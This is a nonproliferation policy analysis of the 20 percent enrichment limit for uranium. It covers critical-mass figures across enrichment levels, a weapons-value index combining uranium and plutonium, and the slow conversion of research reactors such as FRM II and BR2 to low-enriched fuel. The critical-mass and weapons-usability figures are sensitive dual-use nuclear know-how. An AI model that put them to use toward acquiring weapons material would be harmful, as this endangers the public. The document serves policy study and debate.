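There could be a small kink in the curve between the six calculated points, but it is not obvious what would cause one. Going from 20 to 19.75 percent replaces one uranium nucleus in 400 with the other isotope, and fission, neutron capture and neutron slowing all shift in proportion. Interpolation gives a bare critical mass of about 764 kilograms at 20 percent, so dropping to 19.75 percent, just below the legal line, adds only about 2 percent. Within the HEU category, by contrast, the critical mass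 varies about fourteenfold, from 53 kilograms at 93 percent to 764 at 20. In his 1984 testimony, quoted by Cosgrove and Read, J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos called HEU "really a whole area of different materials" and warned against dividing it in black and white.

Lamoreaux's published calculation, which uses a simplified method, gives a critical mass of 916 kilograms at 19.75 percent enrichment and 2,300 kilograms at 19 percent, with no critical mass possible at 18.9 percent. If this were right, the legal line of 20 percent would be very close to a physical limit, with a small margin for safety.

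The cutoff comes from Lamoreaux's method, not from the uranium. In an unlimited mass no neutron can escape, so a chain reaction needs only one new neutron for each one that a nucleus absorbs, but his formula requires two. This causes little error at high enrichment, where fission supplies plenty of neutrons, and his result at 93 percent is within 4 percent of Glaser's. At 30 percent enrichment his result is about 30 percent too low, and below 19 percent the method fails, though Glaser's more detailed calculation still gives a critical mass at 15 percent. Lamoreaux meant the method for teaching and claims close agreement only at high enrichment.

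The true floor is much lower, and the sources nearly agree on it. Cosgrove and Read also give about 6 percent as the minimum for a chain reaction with fast neutrons. The National Research Council says that uranium below 5 percent cannot become critical unless a material such as water slows the neutrons, and Hafstad's report used about the same figure. This is the only boundary on the curve that is set by physics, so a limit there would be easy to defend, but Hafstad had already rejected it as too strict.

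### The step in the rules and the slope in the physics

The IAEA's significant quantity, measured in uranium-235, triples in a single step when enrichment drops below 20 percent. The uranium-235 in a bare critical mass also roughly triples, but gradually, as enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 percent.

A significant quantity is about half a bare critical mass at both 93 percent and 19.75 percent enrichment, but only about a sixth at 20 percent. The IAEA in effect counts the uranium-235 in all HEU as if it were in weapon-grade metal. This is cautious for the lower part of the category, and it makes the drop in strictness at the 20 percent line look sharper than the change in the material.

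The match at 93 and 19.75 percent may be a coincidence. The significant quantity was chosen partly with budgets in mind, so there is little reason to expect it to follow critical mass closely. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, which member states would have to pay for. Schaper describes the significant quantity as a compromise between confidence in verification and its cost.

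### What a bare sphere leaves out

Bare critical mass is useful for comparing materials, but it is a poor estimate of how much uranium a weapon needs, because material placed around the sphere can reflect escaping neutrons back into it. Glaser's calculations show that reflectors lower the critical mass at every enrichment he considered. The National Research Council warns plant workers that water, concrete and even people nearby can reflect neutrons. The amount a weapon needs also depends on the designer's skill, so a stock smaller than the 782-kilogram bare critical mass at 19.75 percent is not necessarily harmless.

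The larger mass needed at lower enrichment is harder to make, move and hide. Glaser found that lower enrichment also worsens other properties that matter for weapons, and he concluded that LEU is plainly unsuitable for a crude device. He describes important qualitative differences between HEU and LEU, based on a comparison of uranium at 19.75 percent with uranium at 45 and 93 percent. This comparison gives strong evidence that 19.75 percent is much worse for a weapon than 45 percent, but little evidence about how 19.75 percent compares with 21 percent. Like critical mass, these other properties change gradually with enrichment, with no break at 20 percent.

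### How much room the physics leaves

A regulator could use the curve to justify several different limits. The bare critical mass at 25 percent enrichment is about 510 kilograms, almost ten times that of weapon-grade uranium, and at 15 percent it is about twenty-five times that of weapon-grade uranium. Lowering the limit makes the material less useful for weapons, and each further percentage point makes a larger difference than the one before. The choice of limit also depends on who might seek the material, how capable they are and what burden a lower limit would place on reactor operators. Experts still dispute how usable uranium below 20 percent would be in practice. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the theoretical lower limit for a practical weapon at about 10 percent.

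Schaper and Glaser disagree less about the 20 percent threshold than it seems. Schaper calls it "arbitrary" because a chain reaction remains possible below it, but she also thinks that any manageable weapon would need uranium enriched well above it. Glaser concludes that his analysis confirms the threshold's usefulness, but he is defending a limit in this region against proposals to fuel new research reactors at 20 to 50 percent, and his case does not depend on the number being exactly 20.

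He also considers a disadvantage of low enrichment that critical mass doesn't account for. Reactor fuel with more uranium-238 produces more plutonium, so lowering the enrichment reduces one weapons risk and increases another. Science & Global Security's *Editor's Note* (2006), which introduces his article, summarises the result as an enrichment too low for a crude nuclear device but high enough to make plutonium production inefficient, and adds that the best figure depends to some extent on the scenario.

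## Why research reactor fuel sits just below 20 percent

Research reactor fuel produces more plutonium when it is less enriched, so the lowest possible enrichment is not the safest. When Glaser added up the weapons value of the uranium and the plutonium in 2006, the total was lowest at about 15 to 20 percent enrichment. This minimum is shallow and shifts with his assumptions, so it supports a limit somewhere in that region better than it supports a limit of exactly 20 percent.

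### More uranium-238, more plutonium

Recovering the plutonium requires chemically separating it from intensely radioactive spent fuel, but it doesn't require an enrichment plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) compares the risks from the uranium and the plutonium to a see-saw. The main worry is the uranium in weapon-grade fuel and the plutonium when the fuel is natural or slightly enriched uranium.

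Glaser quantified this for a model 30-megawatt (thermal) materials testing reactor running 300 days a year. He compared fuels enriched to between 5 and 93 percent, keeping the fuel plate size and the amount of uranium-235 per cubic centimetre of fuel the same. Lowering the enrichment therefore meant adding uranium-238. The figures below assume that operators replace the fuel once 40 percent of its uranium-235 is gone.

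| Enrichment | Uranium needed per year | Plutonium produced per year |
|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 31 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 45 percent | 62 kg | 0.52 kg |
| 30 percent | 91 kg | 0.77 kg |
| 19.75 percent | 136 kg | 1.07 kg |
| 10 percent | 255 kg | 1.80 kg |
| 5 percent | 463 kg | 3.02 kg |

Lowering the enrichment from 93 to 19.75 percent multiplies the plutonium the reactor makes by about 13, but this adds only 1 kilogram a year because 93 percent fuel produces so little. Lowering it further to 5 percent adds another 2 kilograms a year. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so the reactor makes about an eighth of that each year with 19.75 percent fuel and more than a third with 5 percent fuel.

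### Adding uranium and plutonium together

To compare plutonium with uranium of different enrichments, Glaser measured both in critical masses, this time with a neutron reflector around the material. He calculated how many critical masses of uranium were in a year's supply of fresh fuel and a year's output of spent fuel.

He then discounted the uranium according to how much worse it would perform in a weapon. Weapon-grade uranium counts in full, uranium at 45 percent enrichment counts for less than half, and uranium at 19.75 percent counts for 16 percent. Finally, he added the plutonium, also measured in critical masses, with no discount. The index applies to a holder who can separate plutonium and build a sophisticated weapon but cannot enrich uranium.

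| Enrichment of the fuel | Uranium | Plutonium | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 3.88 | 0.02 | 3.90 |
| 45 percent | 1.03 | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| 30 percent | 0.455 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 19.75 percent | 0.175 | 0.27 | 0.445 |
| 10 percent | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 percent | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from moving away from weapon-grade fuel. The index falls by almost 90 percent between 93 and 19.75 percent enrichment. Between 19.75 and 10 percent, the loss of uranium value and the gain in plutonium roughly cancel, and the index ends up about 5 percent higher. At 5 percent enrichment, it is 70 percent higher than at 19.75, entirely because of plutonium. The index does not jump just above the 20 percent line either. Linear interpolation between Glaser's points makes it only about a tenth higher at 22 percent enrichment than at 19.75.

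The minimum is so flat that its location depends on the assumptions, especially the discount on low-enriched uranium. Without the discount, Glaser's figures would give an index of 1.54 at 19.75 percent enrichment, 0.79 at 10 percent and 0.76 at 5 percent, so lower enrichment would look better throughout this range. The IAEA's definitions roughly treat uranium below 20 percent as having no weapons value to someone who cannot enrich it. Under that assumption, only the plutonium would count below 20 percent, and the index at 19.75 percent would drop to 0.27. The assumption itself would therefore create a sharp minimum exactly at the legal limit.

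The result also depends on the weight given to plutonium. Glaser counts it in full, although extracting it from spent fuel is difficult. Halving its weight would give 0.24 at 10 percent enrichment and 0.31 at 19.75, which would favour the lower enrichment. A different refuelling schedule might also favour lower enrichment. If operators replaced the fuel after using 20 percent of its uranium-235 instead of 40, the reactor would need twice as much uranium each year but make only about 15 percent more plutonium.

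Glaser also left deliberate plutonium production out of the index. An operator can put extra uranium into a reactor to make plutonium, and no choice of fuel prevents this.

The case for a limit near 20 percent is stronger when one considers different kinds of holder. Glaser calculated a separate index for a less capable one, who could use only uranium and only in a crude device. It falls from 0.86 at 93 percent enrichment to 0.21 at 45, 0.05 at 30 and 0.002 at 19.75. Plutonium doesn't count here, so going lower can do no harm, but there is almost nothing left to gain. Fuel just below 20 percent is thus close to the best choice against both holders, even if it is not exactly the best against either. (Against a holder with enough enrichment capacity, the choice between LEU and HEU fuel hardly matters.)

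Hafstad had picked the 20 percent limit half a century earlier to protect reactor performance, so none of this explains where the figure came from. Glaser describes it as a coincidence that plutonium production is still fairly low at the enrichments where uranium stops being directly usable in weapons.

### How much uranium fits into a fuel plate

A research reactor's fuel plate is a thin layer of fuel between two sheets of aluminium. Its dimensions are hard to change, because the gaps between plates carry the cooling water and the size of the core determines where the experiments go. An operator who switches to less enriched fuel therefore has to fit more uranium into the same space.

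Glaser's model holds 0.948 grams of uranium-235 in each cubic centimetre of fuel. Dividing this by the enrichment gives the total uranium density required:

- at 93 percent, 0.948 / 0.93 = 1.0 gram per cubic centimetre
- at 19.75 percent, 0.948 / 0.1975 = 4.8 grams
- at 10 percent, 0.948 / 0.10 = 9.5 grams
- at 5 percent, 0.948 / 0.05 = 19 grams

Solid uranium metal has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre. At 5 percent enrichment, the fuel layer would have to be pure metal to hold the required uranium-235, and at lower enrichment even pure metal would not hold enough.

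Manufacturers run into difficulty well before this point. Most research reactor fuel consists of particles of a uranium compound in aluminium. The US National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) puts the practical limit at 50 to 55 percent particles by volume. It gives a density of 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre for a uranium silicide, the densest fuel that had passed its irradiation tests and was on sale. By its figures, particles of a uranium-molybdenum alloy might reach 8.5 grams, and a solid foil of such an alloy up to 15.9. In Glaser's model, these densities would allow enrichments of 19.75, about 11 and about 6 percent respectively.

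The American programme developed silicide fuel to get reactors below the 20 percent limit, which already existed. Glaser chose 0.948 grams because it corresponds to silicide fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment, so the match between that fuel and 19.75 percent is not independent support for the limit.

His model also makes low enrichment look easier than it is, because a converted core needs more uranium-235 than the old one, as Hafstad had already estimated. According to the National Academies committee, it needs 1.2 to 2 times as much, depending on the reactor. Replacing 1 kilogram of weapon-grade uranium in a fuel assembly therefore takes 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent.

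A designer can avoid the density problem by making the core larger, but this spreads the neutrons out and lowers the maximum flux. Some reactors can still use fuel enriched to far below 20 percent. France converted its OSIRIS test reactor in 1980 to an oxide fuel enriched to 7 percent, then switched it to silicide fuel in 1997.

### Fuel between 20 and 50 percent

The most powerful research reactors have compact cores that need more uranium-235 per cubic centimetre than silicide fuel at 19.75 percent can supply without a loss of performance. So in the early 2000s, designers began to consider fuels enriched to between 20 and 50 percent. Germany started its FRM II reactor in Munich on 93 percent fuel in 2004, with an agreement to reduce enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010. The designers of France's Jules Horowitz reactor had originally planned on LEU but were considering 30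 to 35 percent as a fallback.

Performance mattered. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the HEU design for FRM II achieved a maximum flux 35 percent higher than an LEU variant.

Glaser wrote his 2006 article partly to object that designers, operators and licensing authorities had stopped treating the 20 percent limit as strict after two decades of keeping to it. He saw no technical argument that could justify this. On his index, fuel enriched to 30 percent is about 1.5 times as valuable to a weapon maker as fuel at 19.75 percent, and fuel at 45 percent is about 2.6 times as valuable.

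His numbers are good evidence against allowing 45 or 50 percent enrichment. They are weaker evidence against 30 percent, because changing the discount on low-enriched uranium can shift the index by more than the difference between 20 and 30 percent fuel. The better argument against 30 percent is that if a new reactor may use it because its users want more neutrons, the next designer can ask for 35 percent on the same grounds, and there is no physical reason to stop at any particular level.

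In 2016, the National Academies committee reconsidered the question for reactors still running on weapon-grade uranium, for which suitable LEU fuel was an estimated 15 to 20 years away. It recommended that they switch in the meantime to silicide fuel at the lowest practical enrichment. Most would need between 25 and 45 percent and could convert in about five years. The committee also wanted the government to dilute the 20 tonnes of HEU it had set aside for civilian research reactors to the same level, which would have made the change hard to reverse.

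The National Academies had appointed Glaser to this committee, and the two positions are compatible. Fuel enriched to 45 percent is much worse than LEU for a new reactor that could be designed for LEU, but much better than 93 percent fuel for an old reactor that cannot yet convert. By Glaser's index, lowering enrichment from 93 to 45 percent achieves nearly 80 percent of the reduction that full conversion would.

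The committee applied a simpler measure to Glaser's data and got a more modest result. A weapon would need about 3.4 times as much uranium at 45 percent enrichment as at 93 percent, but the reactor also uses about twice as much uranium a year. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives a relative risk of 0.59, compared with 1 for weapon-grade fuel, 0.40 for fuel at 27 percent and 0.32 for fuel at 20 percent. This measure leaves out plutonium and the greater difficulty of using uranium of lower enrichment. The relative risk would also keep falling at enrichments below 20 percent, so the measure is useful for ranking the intermediate fuels but not for showing that 20 percent is the right place to stop.

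The committee estimated that the interim step would avoid using about 3.4 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium over 17 years. This figure overstates the gain, because the reactors would burn a larger amount of less enriched HEU instead. By the committee's measure, that replacement fuel would carry as much risk as 1.4 to 2 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, depending on whether its enrichment was closer to 27 or 45 percent. The 3.4 tonnes also includes about 450 kilograms for FRM II, which by the committee's figures would have needed silicide fuel enriched to 50 to 60 percent.

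Critics were more concerned about what operators would do next than about these sums. *Interim Step on HEU Reactors Proposed* (Reif, 2016) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that runs the conversion programme, thought the proposal conflicted with its policy of minimising civilian HEU. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told Reif that operators would resist the cost and trouble of converting twice, so fewer of them would ever reach LEU. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a similar warning from the international fuel cycle study of 1980, that an intermediate stage "may increase the effort needed in implementing new fuel types".

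In the Belfer Center's *Fresh Thinking on Highly Enriched Uranium Research Reactor Conversions*, William Tobey, a committee member who had overseen the American conversion programme from 2006 to 2009, replied that he expected little delay and thought halving the enrichment would be worth it even if final conversion came later than planned. The committee's measure supports his view over a wide range of delays. If a reactor would otherwise run on weapon-grade fuel for 17 years and could move to 45 percent after five, the interim step would have to delay final conversion by about 18 years before the added risk outweighed the reduction in risk. For a reactor with a 12-year wait, the delay would have to be about 11 years.

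Those are long delays, but Kuperman feared that some reactors would stop at the intermediate stage permanently, which would outweigh any finite saving. Soviet experience gives some reason to doubt that they would. Tobey notes that the Soviet Union at first lowered the enrichment of its research reactor fuel only to levels still above 20 percent, and that Russia, with American help, later converted all the HEU reactors it had supplied outside the former Soviet Union. This does not show whether the intermediate stage delayed those conversions.

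Neither of the projects Glaser criticised has settled the matter. The Jules Horowitz reactor was still under construction in early 2025 (Bignan, Chauvin and colleagues, *Jules Horowitz Reactor (JHR) status as of early 2025*, 2025). FRM II missed its 2010 deadline. Its operator, the Technical University of Munich (TUM), had hoped to use a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. But test plates swelled and burst in 2004, and improved versions also fell short around 2013 (TUM, *Fact check*). The university then turned to the solid alloy foil and now aims for enrichment below 20 percent. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that the manufacturer has made the first full-size plates, using depleted uranium, and plans to irradiate a test assembly with HALEU in 2028. Until the new fuel is ready, the reactor continues to run on HEU.

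## Converting research reactors from highly enriched fuel

Since 1978 the United States has helped operators of research reactors switch from HEU fuel to LEU, and by December 2025 it counted 111 reactors as converted or shut down. Most disputes about conversion have been over whether a particular reactor could operate adequately on less enriched fuel, and there was no test for that as simple as checking a fuel against the 20 percent target.

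### How the target spread

The American programme, Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors, began after the United States had exported weapon-grade fuel for two decades. It gained international backing in 1980, when the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation endorsed the 20 percent limit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the evaluation counted more than 150 research reactors of significant power running on HEU in over 35 countries. It called for these reactors to use fuel enriched to 20 percent or less, with 45 percent as a standard intermediate level for any that had to wait for denser fuel.

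The evaluators also set conditions to protect operators. The new fuel had to be as safe and reliable as the old, and any loss of performance or rise in running costs had to be no more than "marginal". They never put a figure on "marginal", so an operator who didn't want to convert could argue that the loss would be too great. Two decades later, Nuclear Engineering International found interpretations ranging from zero, through 5 percent for Germany's FRM II reactor, to 20 percent or more for Argonne National Laboratory, which provides much of the American programme's technical support.

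The Soviet Union at first cut the enrichment of the fuel it supplied to reactors abroad from 80 percent to 36 percent, which is still highly enriched. Tobey credits Russia with later converting all of these reactors outside the former Soviet Union, but in 2016 the National Academies committee still listed one in North Korea as unconverted.

American export law gave the target some force abroad, because a foreign operator who wants American HEU for a research reactor must promise to switch once a usable LEU fuel exists. In May 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withheld part of the HEU that a Belgian operator had requested, on the grounds that the reactor could convert by 2026. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2023), a research group that reported the decision, had argued this in a submission to the commission. The estimate was too optimistic, since the operator now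 hopes for approval in 2027, but the case shows that outsiders could use the law to challenge a shipment.

In the United States, the rules seem to have had less effect on the most powerful reactors. Under a 1984 federal notice, licensees were to use fuel "as close to 20% as is available and acceptable" to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear Engineering International complained around 2000 that the commission had never applied this requirement to an American reactor.

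In 2004 the US government made conversion part of the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which also removed HEU from sites abroad. The National Academies committee dates the present arrangement to 2015, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) created a conversion office within its Office of Material Management and Minimization.

### Packing more uranium into a plate

If the fuel plates stay the same size, LEU fuel must hold at least 5.6 times as much uranium per cubic centimetre as the weapon-grade fuel it replaces. Dividing an LEU fuel's uranium density by 5.6 gives the highest uranium density of the weapon-grade fuel it could replace.

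| LEU fuel | When developers qualified it | Uranium density (grams per cubic centimetre) | Densest 93 percent fuel it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels on sale in 1980 | Before 1980 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Uranium aluminide | 1982–83 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Uranium oxide | 1983–84 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| Uranium silicide | 1985–86 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles | Not yet for high-performance reactors | Up to 8.5 | 1.5 |
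| Uranium-molybdenum foil | Not yet | Up to 15.9 | 2.8 |

The dates and the densities up to silicide come from Nuclear Engineering International, and the molybdenum figures come from the National Academies. The last column shows the best case. Some reactors need twice as much uranium-235 after conversion as before, which lowers each figure by 40 percent. A designer can gain a little by making the fuel layer thicker.

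Progress was fast at first. In 1980 the evaluators thought that a uranium density of about 3 grams per cubic centimetre might be possible in the longer term, and that advanced fuels could eventually bring 90 percent or more of research reactors below 20 percent enrichment. Developers passed 3 grams within four years and reached 4.8 within six. Many medium-power reactors then converted to silicide fuel.

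Reactors converted more slowly than the supply of suitable fuel allowed, however. Nuclear Engineering International estimated that up to 95 percent of research reactors could have run on LEU since 1985. One obstacle was disposing of the spent fuel. Around 2000, the French reprocessing plant at La Hague accepted only aluminide fuel from research reactors, so operators who chose silicide depended on the United States to take it back, under an offer then due to end in 2006.

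The foil is the densest option because it contains no aluminium, only uranium alloyed with about 10 percent molybdenum. But molybdenum captures about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium does, so the core needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. The alloy also fixes the foil's density, and a designer who needs still more uranium can only make the foil thicker.

One facility has already received uranium-molybdenum fuel. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes the conversion of the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a set of three small cores for experiments and training. One core switched to silicide fuel in 2024. For the other two, a Korean institute turned uranium-molybdenum alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed the powder into small pieces and clad them in aluminium. A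 critical assembly runs at almost no power and its fuel barely heats up or burns, so its conversion is little evidence that the alloy will survive in a powerful reactor.

### Testing, licensing and lost neutrons

Under the American programme, a replacement fuel assembly must have passed irradiation tests, be available for sale from a manufacturer, and suit the particular reactor. A suitable assembly lasts about as long as the old fuel, meets the safety criteria, and allows the reactor to continue its work.

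Irradiation tests take the most time. For each reactor, analysts calculate the highest heat output in any part of the fuel and the largest number of fissions that any part will undergo. Intense heat can damage a plate directly, while fissions produce gas and radiation damage that build up over months. The new fuel has to withstand both extremes, even if they never occur in the same place.

FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* estimates that one round of fuel tests takes four to six years: one to two years of design, a year of manufacturing, a year of irradiation and cooling, and one to two years of examination. Each round builds on the previous one, so a fuel that fails can delay a reactor's conversion by about five years.

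Once a fuel exists, the National Academies committee expects the rest of the process to take less than nine years. The operator needs a feasibility study, a formal decision to convert, a safety analysis, a licence and a supply of fuel. To keep the safety analysis manageable, designers usually leave the cooling channels unchanged, because operators have decades of experience with how heat leaves the old plates.

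Conversion also usually reduces neutron flux. Nuclear Engineering International put the normal loss at about 15 percent for existing LEU fuels and expected around 20 percent for uranium-molybdenum. Its example was FRG-1, a 5-megawatt German reactor that converted in 1991 and cost about $14 million a year to run. The magazine valued the lost neutrons at 15 percent of that, or $2.1 million a year. This is a crude way to price an experiment, but it explains why operators who converted early resented having to compete with reactors that had not.

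Some operators plan to make up for the lost neutrons by raising the power. The University of Missouri Research Reactor and the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee both intended to do this when the National Academies committee reported in 2016. Higher power uses up uranium-235 faster, so each core needs even more of it to run for the same length of time.

### What the count of 111 includes

NNSA describes the Kyoto facility as the 111th research reactor converted or verified as shut down since 1978, but that total probably includes some facilities that are not reactors. An earlier NNSA page, *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, lists 104 reactors and five medical isotope plants, a total of 109. If the newer figure continues that count, about 106 of the 111 are reactors.

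Many of those reactors closed instead of converting. FRM II's operator puts conversions worldwide at over 70, which would mean that roughly a third of the total were shutdowns. Research reactors close for many reasons, including age and lack of money, so the programme can't take credit for all of them. The programme counts a reactor as converted when the operator loads the first LEU assembly, even though most of the core may still be HEU.

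For security, removing the HEU from the site matters more than shutting down the reactor. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor had been out of use since the early 1990s, but NNSA and its partners removed the last of its HEU only in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The shipment contained about 13.5 kilograms of uranium. The fuel had needed guarding for more than thirty years after the reactor shut down.

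Nigeria switched its only operating research reactor to LEU in late 2018, a year and a half after Ghana. *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* (Nunez, 2020) reports that Nigeria's reactor had been the last of Africa's 11 operating research reactors still using HEU.

Producers of medical isotopes have also moved away from HEU. U.S. hospitals use technetium-99m, which comes from molybdenum-99, in over 40,000 diagnostic procedures a day. Producers make molybdenum-99 by irradiating uranium targets in a reactor, and these targets were long made of HEU. According to a presentation published by the NRC, all major producers now use HALEU targets, and the United States no longer exports HEU for this purpose. The reactor that irradiates the targets may still run on HEU, however. Belgium's BR2, which supplies about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, uses fuel enriched to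 93 percent.

The programme is unlikely to finish by 2035, the end date that the National Academies committee reported in 2016. At that point, the committee counted 90 of 162 reactors as converted or shut down. NNSA has since added some 16 to 21 to that count, or about two a year. If the list of 162 still holds, 50 or more remain, and finishing by 2035 would take more than twice that pace, even though the easiest conversions are over.

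### The reactors that remain

FRM II's operator lists eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that still run on HEU. By its figures, all use fuel enriched to 93 percent.

| Reactor | Country | First chain reaction | Thermal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) | United States | 1967 | 250 megawatts |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) | United States | 1965 | 100 megawatts |
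| National Bureau of Standards Reactor (NBSR) | United States | 1967 | 20 megawatts |
| University of Missouri Research Reactor (MURR) | United States | 1966 | 10 megawatts |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology Reactor (MITR) | United States | 1958 | 6 megawatts |
| BR2 | Belgium | 1961 | 100 megawatts |
| High Flux Reactor (RHF) | France | 1971 | 58.3 megawatts |
| FRM II | Germany | 2004 | 20 megawatts |

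These reactors get a high neutron flux from a small core, which leaves little room for extra uranium and places heavy demands on the fuel. Power alone doesn't determine how difficult a reactor is to convert. MITR produces only 6 megawatts but still has no suitable qualified LEU fuel.

Four of the five American reactors are due to convert to the foil, and HFIR to a silicide fuel. According to NNSA, the foil is in its final series of demonstration tests, and the agency will then submit the results to regulators. The operators can convert only after the regulators approve the fuel. In 2016 the estimated wait was 15 to 20 years, which points to the 2030s. The 1980 evaluation already included reactors as large as the ATR in its plans, so the largest reactor on the list has been a candidate for conversion for more than 45 years.

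BR2 may be the first of the eight to convert. Hale (2026), in *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, reports that the Belgian nuclear research centre, SCK CEN, has submitted its safety assessment to the national regulator and hopes for approval in 2027. Argonne has worked on the project for a decade. BR2 runs seven cycles of 30 days a year, and its operators may rearrange the core between cycles to suit different users, so the safety assessment has to cover a range of possible cores.

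Russia has more unconverted reactors than any other country. In 2016 the National Academies committee named 14 Russian or Russian-supplied reactors and critical assemblies that could not be converted with existing LEU fuels. Six of them needed a fuel of their own because they run at high temperature. The committee put seven American and five European reactors in the same position, bringing the total to 26 of the roughly 72 then left worldwide. Its list was not exhaustive, but the gap suggests that fuel density was only one of the reasons reactors had not converted. A government also has to want a conversion before technical work can begin.

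### FRM II

The German case shows how a reactor can be legally required to convert and still run on HEU for two decades. The 2003 operating licence required the Technical University of Munich to convert its reactor by the end of 2010 "provided that a suitable fuel is available". None was available in 2010, and in 2026 the university says none is yet qualified for a reactor of this kind.

The environmental group Bund Naturschutz challenged the reactor's operation in court and lost. *Confirmed in last instance* (2025), a notice from MLZ, the research centre that runs experiments at the reactor, reports that the Federal Administrative Court refused the group a further appeal in August 2025, which made the ruling final. The licence set a strict date for conversion but made it depend on a fuel whose availability nobody could guarantee.

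FRM II's *Objectives of the conversion* states that the licence and the agreement between the German and Bavarian governments require only that enrichment be below 50 percent. The university did not settle on LEU until 2023, after calculations from November 2022 showed that the reactor could in theory run on it. The outer dimensions of the fuel element will stay the same, and the university expects the average loss of neutrons across its instruments to be at most 10 percent.

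The international target may have helped move the project to fuel enriched below 20 percent. The university cites the IAEA and the US Department of Energy's efforts to convert reactors exclusively to LEU, and the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project credits decades of American pressure. But the university turned to the foil for metallurgical reasons after the earlier particle fuel failed, and the foil made a fuel below 20 percent possible anyway, so it is hard to say how much policy influenced the decision.

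The plan has slipped again. Under a December 2020 agreement, the university was to have the documents for a conversion licence ready by the end of 2025. It applied on 17 December 2025, before the deadline. But Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 28.01.2026* (2026), a record of questions in the Bavarian state parliament, shows that the university had sent the environment ministry no documents beyond the application itself.

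In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026, the Bavarian government said the missing documents depend on results from developing, testing and manufacturing the fuel. The reply, in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 10.02.2026* (2026), gives no date for the first LEU fuel element.

In December 2025 the Technical University of Munich (2025) announced that foil plates had withstood two cycles of irradiation in BR2 under conditions like those in FRM II. Earlier fuels had failed similar tests. World Nuclear News reported in November 2026 that Framatome had made full-size plates, but these contained depleted uranium and so cannot show how enriched fuel behaves in a reactor. A HALEU assembly is planned for 2028. If cooling and examining it take as long as the university's estimates suggest, the results will arrive around 2030 or 2031. Licensing and production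 would still have to be finished, so conversion before the early 2030s looks unlikely.

France's Jules Horowitz reactor will face the same problem before it starts up. World Nuclear News' *EU project seeks to develop new research reactor fuel* describes a European project to find LEU fuel for it and FRM II, and reports that the French reactor is expected to start up in the 2030s.

### A new reactor with weapon-grade fuel

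The United States is meanwhile preparing a civilian reactor designed to use HEU. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory will run on uranium dissolved in molten salt, which serves as both fuel and coolant. Its sponsors want to make the first measurements of how such a reactor behaves with fast neutrons. Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023) describes a six-month experiment at 200 kilowatts, with more than 600 kilograms of HEU.

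The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US government urged to stop the HEU test reactor project* (2023) gives the enrichment as 93 percent. Six hundred kilograms of uranium at that level contains 558 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 22 significant quantities. The total is over forty times as much uranium as NNSA and its partners removed from Venezuela in 2026.

The Department of Energy said it needed HEU to keep the reactor small. According to *US urged not to use bomb-grade uranium in nuclear power experiment*, a May 2023 news report, the department calculated that a core using uranium enriched up to 20 percent would be about three times as tall and wide, with 40 times the volume of fuel salt. TerraPower, a reactor company then involved in the project, said the site already handled bomb-grade uranium securely.

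Twenty nonproliferation experts asked the department to suspend the work until it had developed an LEU design. They argued that HEU would be "a convenience rather than a necessity", the Arms Control Association reports. They accepted that using LEU would cause delay and cost somewhat more, but expected it to save money on security.

The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Theft from a guarded federal laboratory during a short experiment seems unlikely. But the experts were also worried about precedent, since American officials had spent 45 years telling foreign operators to accept larger cores or fewer neutrons. An opinion article in Scientific American called the plan "Do as I say, not as I do" and noted that opposition to HEU had helped end an American reactor project in the early 1990s. A foreign operator who was told that the need for a smaller core did not justify using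 HEU could reasonably ask why the United States accepts that justification for a reactor in Idaho.

The project has gone ahead. World Nuclear News' *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development* (2026) reports that the department has approved money for the project's final stage, with a first chain reaction planned for 2027. The laboratory needs 72 to 75 batches of fuel salt and aimed to produce 18 kilograms per batch, or about 1.3 tonnes in total. An LEU core with 40 times the volume would need roughly 50 tonnes, so the sponsors are evidently still building the small HEU version.

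### What a limit on enrichment could and could not do

A single limit of 20 percent let fuel developers, export officials and foreign governments work towards the same goal without negotiating anew for every reactor. Developers knew how dense the fuel had to be for a given core, and a laboratory can measure enrichment without knowing the owner's intentions. Critics of the Idaho reactor had to show only that its fuel was above 20 percent when American policy was to stay below, not that it was dangerous in some new sense.

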